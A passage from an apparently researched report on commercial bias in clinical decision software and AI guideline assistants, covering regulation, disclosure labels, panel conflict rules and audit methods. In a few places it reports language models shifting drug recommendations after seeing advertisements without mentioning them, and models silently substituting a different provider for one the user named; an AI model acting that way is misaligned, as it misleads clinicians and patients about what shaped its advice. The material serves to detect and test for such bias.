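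Certified software will probably still have to let hospitals switch on both kinds of tool, since the law firm Reed Smith noted that even the proposal kept that requirement. Hospitals can also ask for the same facts in their purchase contracts. Large hospital systems can insist on this more easily than small clinics, and users of a free assistant may have no contract to negotiate.

### When the FDA regulates decision software

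A good deal of software falls outside FDA review, although ONC suggests that algorithms are the FDA's concern. In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so the FDA does not review it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued in January, explains how the agency interprets that law.

Software falls outside the definition if it meets four conditions:

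- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general information such as guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional. Software for patients does not qualify.
- The professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

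The last condition decides many cases. If a doctor can check the software's reasoning, the law treats the software much like a textbook, because the doctor still makes the decision. If the doctor cannot check it, the software in effect makes the decision, and the FDA wants evidence that it works. An alert that quotes the cholesterol guideline and lists the patient's age and diagnosis should meet this condition. A score from a model that nobody can explain may not, and advice in an emergency is also doubtful because the doctor has no time to check it.

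The condition concerns the medical basis of a recommendation, and its wording does not require the developer to name a funder. Practice Fusion could cite a journal article as the basis for its menu of pain treatments, and doctors could have read the article without learning that Purdue had paid for the alert.

The January guidance is also more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA's 2022 version treated such software as a device, since a doctor shown only one option has less to weigh. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such a tool if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions.

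The change is sensible for many questions. If a guideline names one antibiotic for a patient, an invented second option would only mislead. But the developer normally first judges whether only one option is appropriate, and a commercial interest could influence that judgement. If a guideline accepts three drugs equally, a tool that names only one should not benefit from the new policy. Omar and colleagues found that advertisements changed models' choices in this situation.

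### Europe

The European Union has a stricter default. Its medical device regulation generally requires an outside body to approve software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, and it has no exemption for advice that a doctor can review. A simple search tool for medical literature may still fall outside the regulation, so developers of guideline assistants have an incentive to describe their products as search tools.

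The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI in such devices as high-risk. Developers must give hospitals and other users instructions that identify the developer and set out the system's purpose, accuracy, known limits and need for human oversight. These overlap with much of the US model card, but they are not required to include who funded the tool. European law therefore does more than HTI-1 did to establish whether software works, but less to establish who was paying for it.

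### What a label might look like

Neither the declarations in guidelines nor the US attributes show a doctor all the interests behind an answer, from the panel's ties to the tool's income. A short label under each answer could show them. The invented example below accompanies an answer to a doctor who asked whether to add an SGLT2 inhibitor for a patient with diabetes and kidney disease.

| Item | Entry |
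|---|---|
| Source guideline | Example Kidney Society, diabetes guideline, recommendation 12, revised March 2025 |
| Strength of recommendation | Conditional ("may be offered") |
| Quality of evidence | Moderate |
| Panel's ties | 7 of 18 voting members received payments from makers of these drugs in the three years before publication. Two of the seven had not declared them. Checked against Open Payments. |
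| Guideline's funder | The society, which receives 30% of its income from drug companies |
| Disagreement | Example Heart Society advises against the drug in patients with symptoms of low blood pressure |
| Tool's funder | Advertising, mainly by drug makers. A maker of this drug class advertised on the tool in the past year. |

The strength of the recommendation comes before the financial information because doctors can use it most directly. The date shows whether newer trials could have changed the advice, and the disagreement shows that another society interprets the evidence differently.

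The entry on ties gives the fraction of members who have them, because "some members reported conflicts" would be true of nearly every guideline. It also states how the developer checked, since "none declared" is a different claim from "none found in payment records". Only a few countries have records good enough to support the second claim.

The developer should fill in the label from a maintained database, not ask the language model to write it. The models in Omar's experiment seldom mentioned the advertisement they had been given, so a model's account of what influenced it is unreliable. The database would also take little work to maintain, because a few hundred guidelines probably cover most common questions, and each needs a new entry only when a panel revises it.

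Seven rows are still too many to show with every answer. An assistant could show the guideline, the strength of the recommendation and a one-line note on money, and link to the rest. Hospital committees could download the complete records for every guideline the tool uses.

### What a label would not fix

A doctor who reads that seven of 18 panel members had ties still does not know how much to discount the recommendation. The estimators in the coin experiment knew about their advisers' incentives and still misjudged how much to discount the advice. There is no precise figure in the research on guidelines either. Doctors could ignore the disclosure or reject a sound recommendation because of it.

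The label would also be limited to what someone had recorded. A company that secretly took money to shape an answer, as Practice Fusion did, probably would not report the payment on the label. A false entry might later give prosecutors a written misstatement to use, but until then it would reassure doctors.

A disclosure label could make careful panels look worse than careless ones, because a society that checks its members' forms against payment records will report more ties than one that accepts the forms as written. Neuman and colleagues found a similar distortion in their comparison of guidelines, where panels that published no declarations appeared to have fewer ties. Unless the label shows how thoroughly each society checked for ties, it rewards societies that don't check.

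Some biases involve no payment to disclose. The models that Ueda and colleagues tested favoured particular brands without any advertisement. A label could accurately list no sponsor and a panel without financial ties, and the answer would still favour the best-known brand. Similarly, if a search keeps returning one society's guideline and misses another's, the label would describe the chosen guideline correctly without explaining why the tool chose it.

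Patients gain little from a label that only their doctor or insurer sees. If an insurer refuses to cover treatment based on a coverage tool's recommendation, the patient may never learn that the contractor running the tool earns a share of the savings, and could not switch to another reviewer even if they did.

Disclosure also helps only when a better option exists, and for many conditions there may be no guideline without conflicted authors. Reducing the ties themselves would require limits on who may write the guideline or build the tool.

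## Can rules on who sits on guideline panels apply to those who build the tools?

Guideline bodies already limit who may chair a panel, sit on it or vote. Those limits work for software when a known group approves a particular recommendation, as when a hospital committee approves an alert. They work poorly for guideline assistants, because nobody votes on the answers and the company that runs the tool may itself have the conflict of interest.

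### What the rules require

Two sets of rules on conflicts of interest matter most. The Institute of Medicine (2011) included limits on conflicts in its standards for trustworthy guidelines. The Guidelines International Network (GIN), which connects more than 100 guideline organisations, published nine principles on conflicts in 2015.

| | Institute of Medicine, 2011 | GIN, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | No conflicts "whenever possible"; members with conflicts make up no more than a minority | Make every possible effort to leave out people with direct financial or relevant indirect conflicts |
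| Chair | Neither the chair nor a co-chair should have a conflict | No direct financial or relevant indirect conflict; if one is unavoidable, a co-chair without conflicts leads the panel |
| Voting | No separate rule | Nobody with a direct financial conflict decides the direction or strength of a recommendation, though experts with conflicts may discuss individual topics |
| Investments and marketing | Members sell investments in affected companies and leave their advisory boards and marketing activities | No separate rule |
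| Funders | No role in developing the guideline | No separate rule |
| Enforcement | No separate rule | An oversight committee writes and applies the rules |

A direct financial conflict is typically a payment from a company that the advice could affect. An indirect one might be a career spent promoting one treatment. The 2011 standards accept that some panels cannot work without members with conflicts, such as specialists who earn much of their income from the services under review.

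Neither set covers the organisations that publish guidelines in much detail. A society can take industry money for its conferences, pay for a guideline out of its general budget and still claim that no company funded the guideline.

### How well guideline bodies follow them

In the three years or so after GIN published its principles, many Canadian guidelines fell short of these rules. Disease groups and professional societies produced 18 of the 21 national guidelines from 2016 to 2018 that recommended a first-line drug, or screening that leads to drug treatment. Fourteen of those 18 organisations reported industry funding on their websites, and all 14 had a funder that made a drug recommended in their guideline. None of the 14 mentioned this funding in the guideline.

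Fourteen of the 18 guidelines published members' interests. In 12 of them at least one member had a financial conflict, and on average 56% of members did. All eight that also named a chair had a conflicted chair or co-chair. The other three guidelines came from government-sponsored bodies and reported no industry funding. The sample is small, with one guideline per organisation, and does not show whether the conflicts affected the advice.

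The problem extends beyond Canada. Brems, Davis and Clayton (2021), in *Analysis of conflict of interest policies among organizations producing clinical practice guidelines*, examined 46 organisations that had each published at least five guidelines in 2018 and 2019. Thirty-six had a public policy on conflicts in guidelines, and only one met all seven of the 2011 standards that the researchers could check. Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2012), in *Conflict of Interest Policies for Organizations*, had found no policy that met all seven, so policies had improved little in nearly a decade.

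Organisations also broke their own rules. Sixteen of the 36 policies limited conflicted members to a minority, and 12 of those 16 organisations exceeded the limit in at least one of the five guidelines that Brems and colleagues checked. Fifteen policies barred conflicted chairs, but ten of those organisations had one anyway. These counts may be somewhat too high, because the researchers included every interest a member declared, even if the organisation had judged it irrelevant to the guideline.

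Only 15 of the 60 organisations that described their conflict-of-interest policies to Campsall and colleagues had a procedure for dealing with violations. French law is much stricter. It bars people with conflicts from guideline work, and anyone who hides a relevant interest risks up to five years in prison and a fine of €75,000.

### Whether the rules change the advice

The best evidence that the rules affect recommendations comes from the same survey. Campsall and colleagues listed 18 procedures for handling conflicts, asked which each organisation used, and compared the answers with the organisations' 158 guidelines.

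For each additional procedure, guidelines contained 9% fewer positive recommendations about patented products (rate ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 0.95) and 32% more negative ones (1.32, 1.09 to 1.60). If this pattern holds at every step, an organisation with five more procedures than another would make about 38% fewer positive recommendations about these products (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62).

For drugs and devices in general, the number of positive recommendations did not change with the number of procedures (1.00, 0.98 to 1.02). The difference appeared only for patented products, as one would expect if the rules reduce industry influence, because companies gain most from products that nobody else can sell.

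Still, the study does not prove that the rules caused the difference. Organisations chose their own policies, and those with many rules may also be more sceptical of new drugs or employ better methodologists. They may also write about diseases with fewer patented treatments, and the analysis did not adjust for specialty.

Another problem is that some rules may be newer than the guidelines they supposedly influenced, because the guidelines dated from 2012 and organisations described their policies between December 2013 and April 2014. Some rules were also poorly followed. Of 41 organisations that required most panel members to be free of conflicts, 25 published a guideline in which most members declared industry ties.

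The result for negative recommendations rests on only about 30 such recommendations across the 158 guidelines. Fewer positive recommendations are also not always better, because some patented drugs deserve a recommendation. The study makes it more plausible that strict policies restrain panels, but it is weak evidence of what the same rules would do in a software company.

### The objection that strict rules exclude expertise

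Excluding everyone with industry ties can leave a panel without the specialists who know a drug best. For a rare disease, every specialist may have ties.

One reply is that judging evidence and supplying it are different jobs. A judge in a dispute over a building contract does not need to be an engineer, because engineers can testify. A panel of methodologists and clinicians from neighbouring fields could likewise question the specialists and then decide without them. GIN's principles allow this, and the Japanese gout panel described earlier did something similar. But a judge usually hears from experts on both sides, whereas most of the experts on a new drug may have worked for the same company, so the panel would need to look for critics.

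Panels can also recruit more widely, for instance among younger clinicians who have not yet built industry ties. If a society announces its rules early, specialists who want to write guidelines can decide whether to accept company fees. These replies are convincing for common conditions, where many people are qualified to serve, but weaker for rare diseases, where allowing a few declared conflicts may be better.

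The objection is weaker for most decisions about software. A company needs experts to build a tool, but it can usually find a clinician without ties to the drug's maker to check the wording of one recommendation in an alert.

### Who makes the equivalent decisions for software

Several groups share the decisions that a panel would make for a guideline. Some people choose the documents an assistant searches, and others write alert rules or model prompts. Developers commonly pay clinicians to rate draft answers, then train the model to produce answers like the highly rated ones. Someone also approves each release. The table shows how well four panel rules fit each group.

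| Who decides | Chair without conflicts | Conflicted people in a minority | Conflicted people do not vote | Funders kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital committee approving an alert | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Staff who choose an assistant's sources | Fits the person in charge | Fits if a group decides | Fits decisions about a single guideline | Fails if the company depends on advertisers |
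| Staff who write alert rules | Fits the clinical lead | Fits poorly, as one or two people may write a rule | Fits, since each rule covers one topic | Fits if no sponsor helps write the rule |
| Staff who write an assistant's prompts | Fits the clinical lead | Fits poorly, for the same reason | Fails, since one prompt affects every topic | Fails if the company depends on advertisers |
| Clinicians who rate answers for training | Fits whoever writes the scoring instructions | Fits, topic by topic | Fits, since other raters can take the question | Fits drug makers, but the developer pays the raters |
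| Managers who approve releases | Fits only on paper | Fails, since all of them work for the company | Fails, since nobody without the conflict remains | Fails, since the company is the funder |

The hospital committee is the closest match to a guideline panel. Suppose a committee of nine is considering whether an alert should preselect an SGLT2 inhibitor for patients with heart failure. A pharmacist without industry ties chairs the meeting. Two cardiologists who have given paid lectures for the drug's maker explain the trials and then leave, and the other seven decide. The software vendor may demonstrate the alert, but neither the vendor nor a drug maker drafts its clinical text.

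Some hospitals already have a body that could do this. Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, has an AI Governance Committee. *Establishing responsible use of AI guidelines* (Saenz, Centi and colleagues, 2024) proposes ways to introduce AI responsibly, and the committee contributed to those proposals. A hospital committee should also be independent of the finance department, since the panel rules do not cover the hospital's own interest in billable care.

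Panel rules also suit raters, though the match is less obvious. A clinician who scores 500 answers about diabetes drugs in effect votes 500 times on how the model should answer. In the United States, a developer can look up physicians in Open Payments and send questions about a company's drug only to raters that company has not paid. This would be easier than finding a whole panel without ties, because a rater with a conflict over one drug can still score answers about others. It would not fully solve the problem, because training on rated answers can also change how a model responds to questions nobody rated.

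### No vote to withdraw from

GIN's principle on voting assumes that people settle the direction and strength of a recommendation at an identifiable moment. An assistant's recommendations have no such moment, and when a doctor asks which of three drugs to add, the person who wrote the assistant's prompt may never have thought about them.

An instruction to "prefer newer evidence", for example, could favour recently launched drugs, since those have the newest trials, even though it sounds neutral and mentions no product. An employee with shares in one drug maker could recuse themselves from a decision about that maker's product, but it is unclear what they should withdraw from here.

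Companies could create decisions that people with conflicts of interest can withdraw from. For the most common treatment questions, a clinical group could approve a reference answer, including its strength of recommendation, and staff could compare the assistant's answers with it. Panel rules would then apply to that group. Covering less common questions this way would be expensive, and the assistant might still answer an unusual case in a way the group never considered.

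### When the company has the conflict

If a company earns most of its income from drug advertising, replacing one employee with another does not remove the conflict. Every manager who approves a release depends on the same income, and many probably own shares. The rules for panels are least developed for conflicts of the organisation itself, and applying them to software companies would carry over this weakness. None of the 14 industry-funded organisations in the Canadian sample described a way to manage its own conflict, and only 24 of the 60 in Campsall's survey had a standing committee to oversee such conflicts.

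One possible remedy is independent oversight. A medical society that depends on industry money could hire a university ethics centre to approve panel members and monitor contact with sponsors. An AI company could give an outside body similar powers over its choice of sources, its prompts and its scoring instructions. That body would need access to the company's internal records, the right to publish its findings and some power to delay a release.

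The overseer's own income matters too. The overseer that prosecutors required for Practice Fusion relied on the company for access and payment, and prosecutors later alleged that the company had obstructed it. Hospitals that use a tool could jointly pay the overseer instead, though many would probably prefer that someone else pay. Developers also update their models every few months, so the overseer could not examine every answer and would have to focus on decisions that affect many answers at once.

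Another remedy is to separate commercial staff from clinical staff. Sales staff would have no say in which topics the clinical team works on, and clinical staff would not see advertising income by disease or earn bonuses based on it. The company would record any contact between the two groups. At Practice Fusion, the sales team developed the opioid alert as a commercial product and the chief medical officer approved it. A rule against sponsors and sales staff helping to design alerts would have prohibited this arrangement, but someone would have had to enforce it.

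Six of the 60 guideline bodies in Campsall's survey went further and hid funders' names from panel members. This would be harder at a company that shows advertisements beside its answers, because employees can see who is paying. The separation between clinical and sales staff also stops below the chief executive, who is responsible for both the answers and the income. It protects clinical staff from pressure by sales staff, but it doesn't change the company's overall interest.

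Guideline bodies are commonly advised to accept commercial money only from companies with no interest in the topic, and to avoid relying on a single sponsor. A society writing about back pain could take money from a company that makes only eye drops. The maker of a general medical assistant cannot do this with drug companies, because the assistant answers questions about every disease. The maker could still sell advertising for unrelated products, such as recruitment services or conferences, or charge users. Both would probably bring in less money, but they would reduce the conflict of interest, which oversight and separation only manage.

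### AI tools that help write guidelines

The line between writing guidelines and building software is becoming less clear because medical societies have begun to use AI companies' tools in their guideline work. The American Academy of Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery Foundation, which represents ear, nose and throat specialists, has a strong reason to use them. According to the AAO-HNS Bulletin (2025), it had eight new guidelines and five updates waiting for development, and its products normally go five to ten years between updates.

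In March 2026 OpenEvidence and the foundation announced a method that compares each recommendation with current research. It flags both the recommendations that new evidence supports revising and those it reaffirms. The foundation has applied it to several guidelines. An OpenEvidence vice president led the project, and the announcement mentions no rules on conflicts of interest.

Specialists still review the flagged recommendations, which limits the company's influence. But the flags influence which recommendations the society reopens, and the National Academies committee warned that industry ties could affect the choice of topics, among other steps. If a tool flagged promising trials of new drugs more quickly than evidence against old ones, it would skew which recommendations were reconsidered, even if the panel judged every flagged item fairly. There is no evidence that OpenEvidence's tool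 does this. The foundation could check by running an independent search for one guideline and comparing the results, paying most attention to recommendations that the tool did not flag.

ASCO, the cancer doctors' society, chose a different kind of partner, Wolters Kluwer, which publishes UpToDate. Wolters Kluwer (2025) announced that it was building the ASCO Guideline Generator with Google's Gemini models. The system has the GRADE method built in and keeps an auditable record of evidence, discussions and decisions. In December 2025, The ASCO Post's *ASCO and AI in Oncology Rooted in Human Centered Care* still gave early 2026 as the expected date for the system.

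An audit record would help enforce panel rules by letting an overseer see whether a member who should have stayed out of a decision had edited the text, which a published guideline does not show. According to Google Cloud (2025), ASCO's separate assistant for doctors draws only on the society's published guidelines, so ASCO's panel rules cover all the documents the assistant uses, though not the model that writes the answers.

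*GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of AI in guideline writing. Its system uses language models to search for and select studies, extract the data, rate the evidence and draft a recommendation. Two models work in parallel on the middle steps, and a human expert intervenes when their results differ too much. Experts also define the question and make the final decision.

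The researchers used GUIDE to update British advice on artificial lenses for cataract patients. The update took 192 minutes, including 65 minutes of experts' time, while a separate team working without GUIDE took 23 days. Both versions replaced a 2017 recommendation against multifocal lenses, which help patients see at more than one distance, with advice to consider them. Fifteen outside specialists rated the recommendations without knowing where they came from. Ten agreed with the GUIDE version, 11 with the human team's and two with the original.

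Human judgement seems to have mattered. On 12 earlier test questions, the researchers removed the experts, the program that checks for disagreements and one of the two models. With these removed, the number of draft recommendations that exactly matched the official ones fell from ten to six. Because the researchers removed all three at once, the result does not show how much the experts contributed. The main model, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, and a newer model might need less help.

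In GUIDE's final drafting step for the cataract update, the panel had two human specialists and six simulated members, including the chair and a "patient". The simulated members have no shares or consulting fees, so they would pass any conflict check. But all six run on GPT-4.1, so their agreement is closer to one opinion repeated than to six independent ones. Ueda's brand-name experiments, described earlier, also show that models can favour products without any payment. If panels count simulated members at all, they should not count them towards a majority of members without conflicts.

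The system's check for disagreement has a similar weakness, because it doesn't alert the expert when both models make the same mistake or share the same preference. In the first 12 tests, all the remaining errors in data extraction were missing numbers that the check hadn't flagged. The specialists also made choices that the software had missed, such as adding cost to the outcomes under review, so conflict rules still matter for them even though they did only about a third of the work by time.

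GIN has begun to extend its own rules to AI. *Guidelines International Network* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight principles for using AI in guideline work, including transparency and accountability, but does not focus on tools for treating patients.

Marques-Cruz, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026) are more specific about conflicts in the later *GIN-McMaster Guideline Development Checklist Extension for Integrating Artificial Intelligence*. They ask panel members to declare financial interests and intellectual property in AI tools, and suggest that people with significant conflicts not help choose the tool, though they may contribute elsewhere.

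The team applied the checklist to a guideline on allergic rhinitis (hay fever) that had used AI and found that its panel had not addressed conflicts of interest related to AI. Two of the checklist's 14 authors disclosed that they work for and own shares in Evidence Prime, an AI vendor. Their own rule would have let them help write a guideline but not choose its software.

The checklist's conflict items mainly cover the panel's ties to AI companies, so they could miss those companies' ties to drug makers. A society could address this by asking each AI vendor which drug and device companies pay it, and by excluding vendors that earn money from makers of the products under review.

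AI can also help societies check their own work. Knauer et al. (2026) found that language models were not stable enough to write guidelines alone, but that they detected a median of 16.5 formal errors per document when auditing existing guidelines. A society could use similar software to compare members' declarations with payment records, which volunteers seldom have time to do.

For many questions, no official guideline exists. OpenEvidence is trying to fill that gap with EvidenceGrade, an automatic version of GRADE that its own physicians and engineers developed, according to HIT Consultant (2026). The company's staff decide how to turn GRADE's judgements into software, and for these questions no society has a panel whose rules could cover the staff. They would have to follow such rules only if the company chose to adopt them, or if hospitals or regulators required it to.

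## How can a deployed tool be tested for commercial bias?

Comparing a tool's advice with a guideline can miss commercial bias, as the earlier example of four drugs showed. Testers can also trace the advice to its source, change one commercial feature and compare the answers, compare the advice with guidelines from bodies that have strict conflict-of-interest rules, and track what doctors prescribe after the tool's content changes. None of these checks catches everything, and they differ considerably in cost and in the access they need.

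### Why guideline concordance is not enough

Testers measure guideline concordance by writing patient cases and counting how often the tool's advice agrees with a guideline. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), published in November, describes a large test of this kind. The team, mostly from Google, used a language model to turn 436 articles from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, into structured criteria and decision trees. The model then used these to write patient cases, and 3,200 of them make up the main test. A second model graded each answer from 4 (acceptable) to 1 (a major deviation, such as recommending a contraindicated drug).

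This kind of test measures things that matter to patients. Fewer than 1% of answers contained a major deviation, and models did worse at planning treatment than at diagnosis. They scored 11.1 percentage points higher on the US version of a case than on the international version, which matters to hospitals outside the United States. When nine primary care doctors saw an AI's recommendations, the share of their plans given the top grade rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. Part of that gain may reflect longer plans, because the grading penalises omissions more than unnecessary tests.

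However, the grading cannot detect a preference among acceptable drugs, because any clinically appropriate alternative, such as an "equivalent drug from the same class", gets the top grade. This rule makes sense for a safety test, but a tool could recommend the same company's statin to every patient who needed one without losing marks.

The test also inherits any bias in its source. If a panel recommends a drug too readily, a tool that repeats the advice gets full marks and a more cautious tool loses marks. A test built on the 2004 sepsis guidelines would have penalised a tool for leaving out Xigris. Bergamaschi and colleagues removed the lists of contributors from the articles before processing them. This is normal, but it means nobody can use the benchmark to check whether scores differ between articles with and without contributors who had industry ties.

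Low concordance with guidelines does not prove bias either. *Position* points out that guidelines set generic professional standards and do not describe the best treatment for an individual patient, so a tool may depart from one for a good reason.

### Tracing advice to its source

To trace an alert, a reviewer compares each rule with the guideline passage it came from, checking the patients covered, the thresholds, the exceptions, the strength of the recommendation and any options the screen preselects. The reviewer records every difference, who chose it and why. Most differences will have innocent explanations, such as an old kidney-function limit that nobody updated. Tracing would have exposed the Practice Fusion alert, which offered extended-release opioids to patients for whom the CDC guideline advised against them.

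An assistant has no fixed rules, so the reviewer has to trace its answers to their sources. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes software that splits an answer into individual claims and links each one to a source document. *When fluency outpaces provenance* recommends asking whether each source exists, supports the claim, and is adequate for the reader's situation. The last question matters most for commercial bias, because a company-funded review may support a claim and still be a poor basis for choosing a drug.

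Unsupported claims are common for reasons unrelated to money. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) reports that an earlier audit, SourceCheckup, found that half or more of language models' medical responses were not fully supported by the web sources they cited. A reviewer therefore needs to check whether the errors keep favouring one company's product, which would deserve an investigation. Errors that favour many different products suggest carelessness.

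Reviewers could use a language model to check thousands of answers, but such graders often miss omissions. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which eight grader designs could barely tell a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. They were much better at spotting added or altered facts. Commercial bias can easily take the form of an omission, such as leaving out a cheaper alternative, so clinicians should check for omissions themselves.

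Tracing a tool's output to its sources will not catch a rule that exactly copies a biased guideline. It will also miss an answer that follows one society's guideline when another society disagrees, because the reviewer sees only the sources the tool used. Tracing can show that a rule departs from its source but not why, so it would not have revealed Purdue's payment to Practice Fusion.

Tracing will also become harder if US vendors stop supplying source attributes for predictive tools.

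### Paired tests

Testers can copy Omar and colleagues' experiment, which gave models the same cases with and without a drug advertisement. Shryock reports that the researchers want developers and health systems to run such tests themselves.

Another version of the test replaces a brand name in the question with the generic name. The models tested in *When helpfulness backfires* could match brand and generic names almost perfectly. For most drugs, there is no medical reason for a model that can match the two names to change its advice.

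The tester can also swap a guideline from a panel with industry ties for one from an independent panel. If the two guidelines disagree, the swap will often change the answers, because models respond strongly to the text they receive. On cases where the guidance had recently changed, Bergamaschi and colleagues found that supplying the new edition raised adherence by 15 percentage points on average, while supplying the old one lowered it to well below the level models reached with no text. The swap shows how much the answers depend on the choice of guideline, but not which guideline is biased.

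Paired tests can find only the influences that testers think to vary, and they miss built-in preferences such as the favourite brands in Ueda's study. Comparing a tool's choices with real prescribing can help reveal these preferences. Wanjek notes that the products the models chose often differed from the ones doctors prescribe.

Small details of a test can also change its result. When Maier and colleagues repeated the sponsored-flight experiments, they found three ways to implement them incorrectly that the original paper's description did not rule out and that produced no visible error. Testers should therefore publish their code. The wording of the request also made a large difference in those experiments, so testers should try several wordings of each question, including ones that real doctors have typed.

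*Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* found only two studies of commercial structure or repeated brand choices in consumer health, and neither showed systematic commercial steering. It also cites a software development study in which seven models favoured particular providers and sometimes silently replaced a service the user had named. A medical tester could copy that design by asking about a named generic drug and counting how often the answer switches to another product.

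### How many answers a paired test needs

The number of answers depends mainly on the size of the effect the tester wants to detect. Testers commonly choose 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm if the advertisement has no effect, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size. If every answer is independent of the others, the number needed in each condition is approximately

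n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the share of answers choosing the drug without the advertisement and p₂ is the share with it. The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance and power: (1.96 + 0.84)², before rounding.

The advertisements in Omar's study caused an average rise from 35% to 47.6%. For a rise of that size, the sum in square brackets is 0.2275 + 0.2494 = 0.4769, and the squared difference is 0.126² = 0.0159. The formula gives 236, so the tester needs about 240 answers with the advertisement and 240 without it. For a rise from 35% to 40%, the sum is almost the same, but the squared difference is only 0.0025, so the tester needs about 1,470 answers in each condition. A small test that finds nothing may therefore have missed a shift of five percentage points, which would be worth a lot of money to a drug maker.

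A tester cannot reach these numbers just by repeating a few cases. Suppose a tester has 33 cases and asks each one eight times, which gives 264 answers in each condition. If the model answers a given case the same way every time, the seven repeats add nothing, and the tester really has 33 pieces of information. Answers to one case are usually similar without being identical. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of answers by

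1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of answers per case and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, the 264 answers are worth about 264 ÷ 4.5 = 59 independent ones.

A paired test recovers some of this loss because it compares each case with itself. But an advertisement may affect one case strongly and another not at all, and only testing new cases can show how often each happens. In Omar's study, an advertisement completely reversed a model's choice in a few cases. Running one of those cases a hundred more times would confirm the result only for that one invented patient.

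Bergamaschi and colleagues handled repeated runs correctly. They ran every model five times on each case, averaged the five grades, and calculated the margin of error by resampling whole cases instead of individual answers.

A tester who tries advertisements for 20 drugs at 5% significance should expect one false positive on average even if none of the advertisements influences the tool, so any surprising result needs a second run on new cases.

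### Comparing the tool with stricter guideline bodies

One way to test a tool is to find questions on which a medical society with extensive industry ties disagrees with a body that has strict conflict-of-interest rules. The tester asks the tool each question and records which body's position the answer matches.

Suppose the tester finds 50 disagreements in which the society favours a newer, more expensive drug. A tool with no leaning would side with the society about 25 times. It would do so 35 times or more in less than 1% of such tests, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for a count that high.

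Software can produce answers in bulk to compare with a commercial tool's. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes an assistant that answers only from the guidelines of Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and is instructed to say when no relevant NICE guideline exists. A tester could put the same questions to this assistant and the commercial tool, then have clinicians check a sample of the differences.

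A tool may favour the society's advice for reasons other than money. Many models favour US practice, as the gap between US and international cases shows, and a British body may differ from a US society because local practice differs. The stricter body's advice may also be out of date. NICE considers cost to the health service, a different kind of interest, so its advice may lean towards cheaper drugs.

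Testers can narrow the possible explanations by adding questions on which guidelines disagree about treatments that no company sells exclusively. A tool that favors American advice in general should follow the American society on those questions too. If it does so only when a patented drug is involved, commercial influence becomes more likely. The contrast between patented and other products was also the most informative result in Campsall's survey of guideline bodies.

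This check covers only the conditions that an independent body has addressed. For a rare disease, there may be no such guideline.

### Watching what doctors prescribe

The most direct evidence comes from prescriptions. The tester compares doctors' prescribing before and after a change in their software, then makes the same comparison over the same period for doctors whose software did not change. Subtracting the second group's change in prescribing from the first group's removes trends common to both.

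In *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, Li and Zhou (2025) did this for Practice Fusion's opioid alert using public data. Federal records of an incentive programme list the health-record software that doctors adopted, and Medicare publishes each doctor's prescriptions by year. Li and Zhou compared 5,401 doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion with about 52,000 others in the same areas and specialties. The table shows the unadjusted average number of long-acting opioid prescriptions per doctor per year.

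| | 2013–15, before the alert | 2016–18, alert running | 2019–21, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion doctors | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| Other doctors | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |
| Difference | −1.3 | −0.1 | +0.8 |

Prescribing fell in both groups as opioid rules tightened, but it fell more slowly among Practice Fusion's doctors. Without the comparison group, their decline might have made the alert look harmless, or even helpful.

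After adjusting for differences between doctors, areas and patients, Li and Zhou estimated that the alert raised long-acting opioid prescriptions by 5.9% while it was running, or about 0.8 a year per doctor. At that rate, the 5,401 doctors wrote roughly 13,000 extra prescriptions over three years for Medicare patients alone, which makes the prosecutors' figure of tens of thousands plausible. The two groups had followed similar trends before the alert, and prescriptions for short-acting opioids, which the alert was not meant to promote, did not change significantly. Both findings make other explanations less likely, although doctors did not choose their software at random.

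The gap widened to 11.6% after Practice Fusion removed the alert, and it persisted among doctors who moved or changed employer. Orders for platelet counts, by contrast, returned to their old level when a hospital reversed a default. Perhaps an alert that seems to give medical advice changes what doctors believe, while a default only saves them a click. The lasting effect was smaller in states where the 2020 settlement attracted more attention. A hospital that discovers a biased alert should therefore switch it off and tell its doctors.

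This check is slow, because the harm has to occur before anyone can measure it. It also needs a comparison group, and there is none if a vendor updates every customer on the same day. A hospital can create one by introducing a new alert in a random half of its clinics first. Outside researchers have no equivalent of the federal list of software users for guideline assistants, so they cannot tell which doctors rely on a particular assistant. Even if prescriptions clearly rise, the extra ones may not have been wrong.

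### An audit of 41 models

A public audit by Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), *Curbside Chatbots*, could serve as a model for testing medical assistants. It examined which mental health treatments 41 language models from eight developers recommend. The researchers wrote 19 cases, 17 describing a condition such as depression or insomnia and two describing ordinary grief or stress. They wrote each case in three versions, as if by a clinician, a relative or the patient. For each version, they asked one general question about what the model would recommend and four more about medications, therapy, procedures and apps.

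The team sent every combination to every model three times, for a total of 19 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 41 = 35,055 answers. A language model then extracted each treatment named and recorded whether the answer recommended it. To check this step, eight team members coded 200 answers, with two people coding each answer. The model agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with one another on whether an answer advised against a treatment (0.83 versus 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

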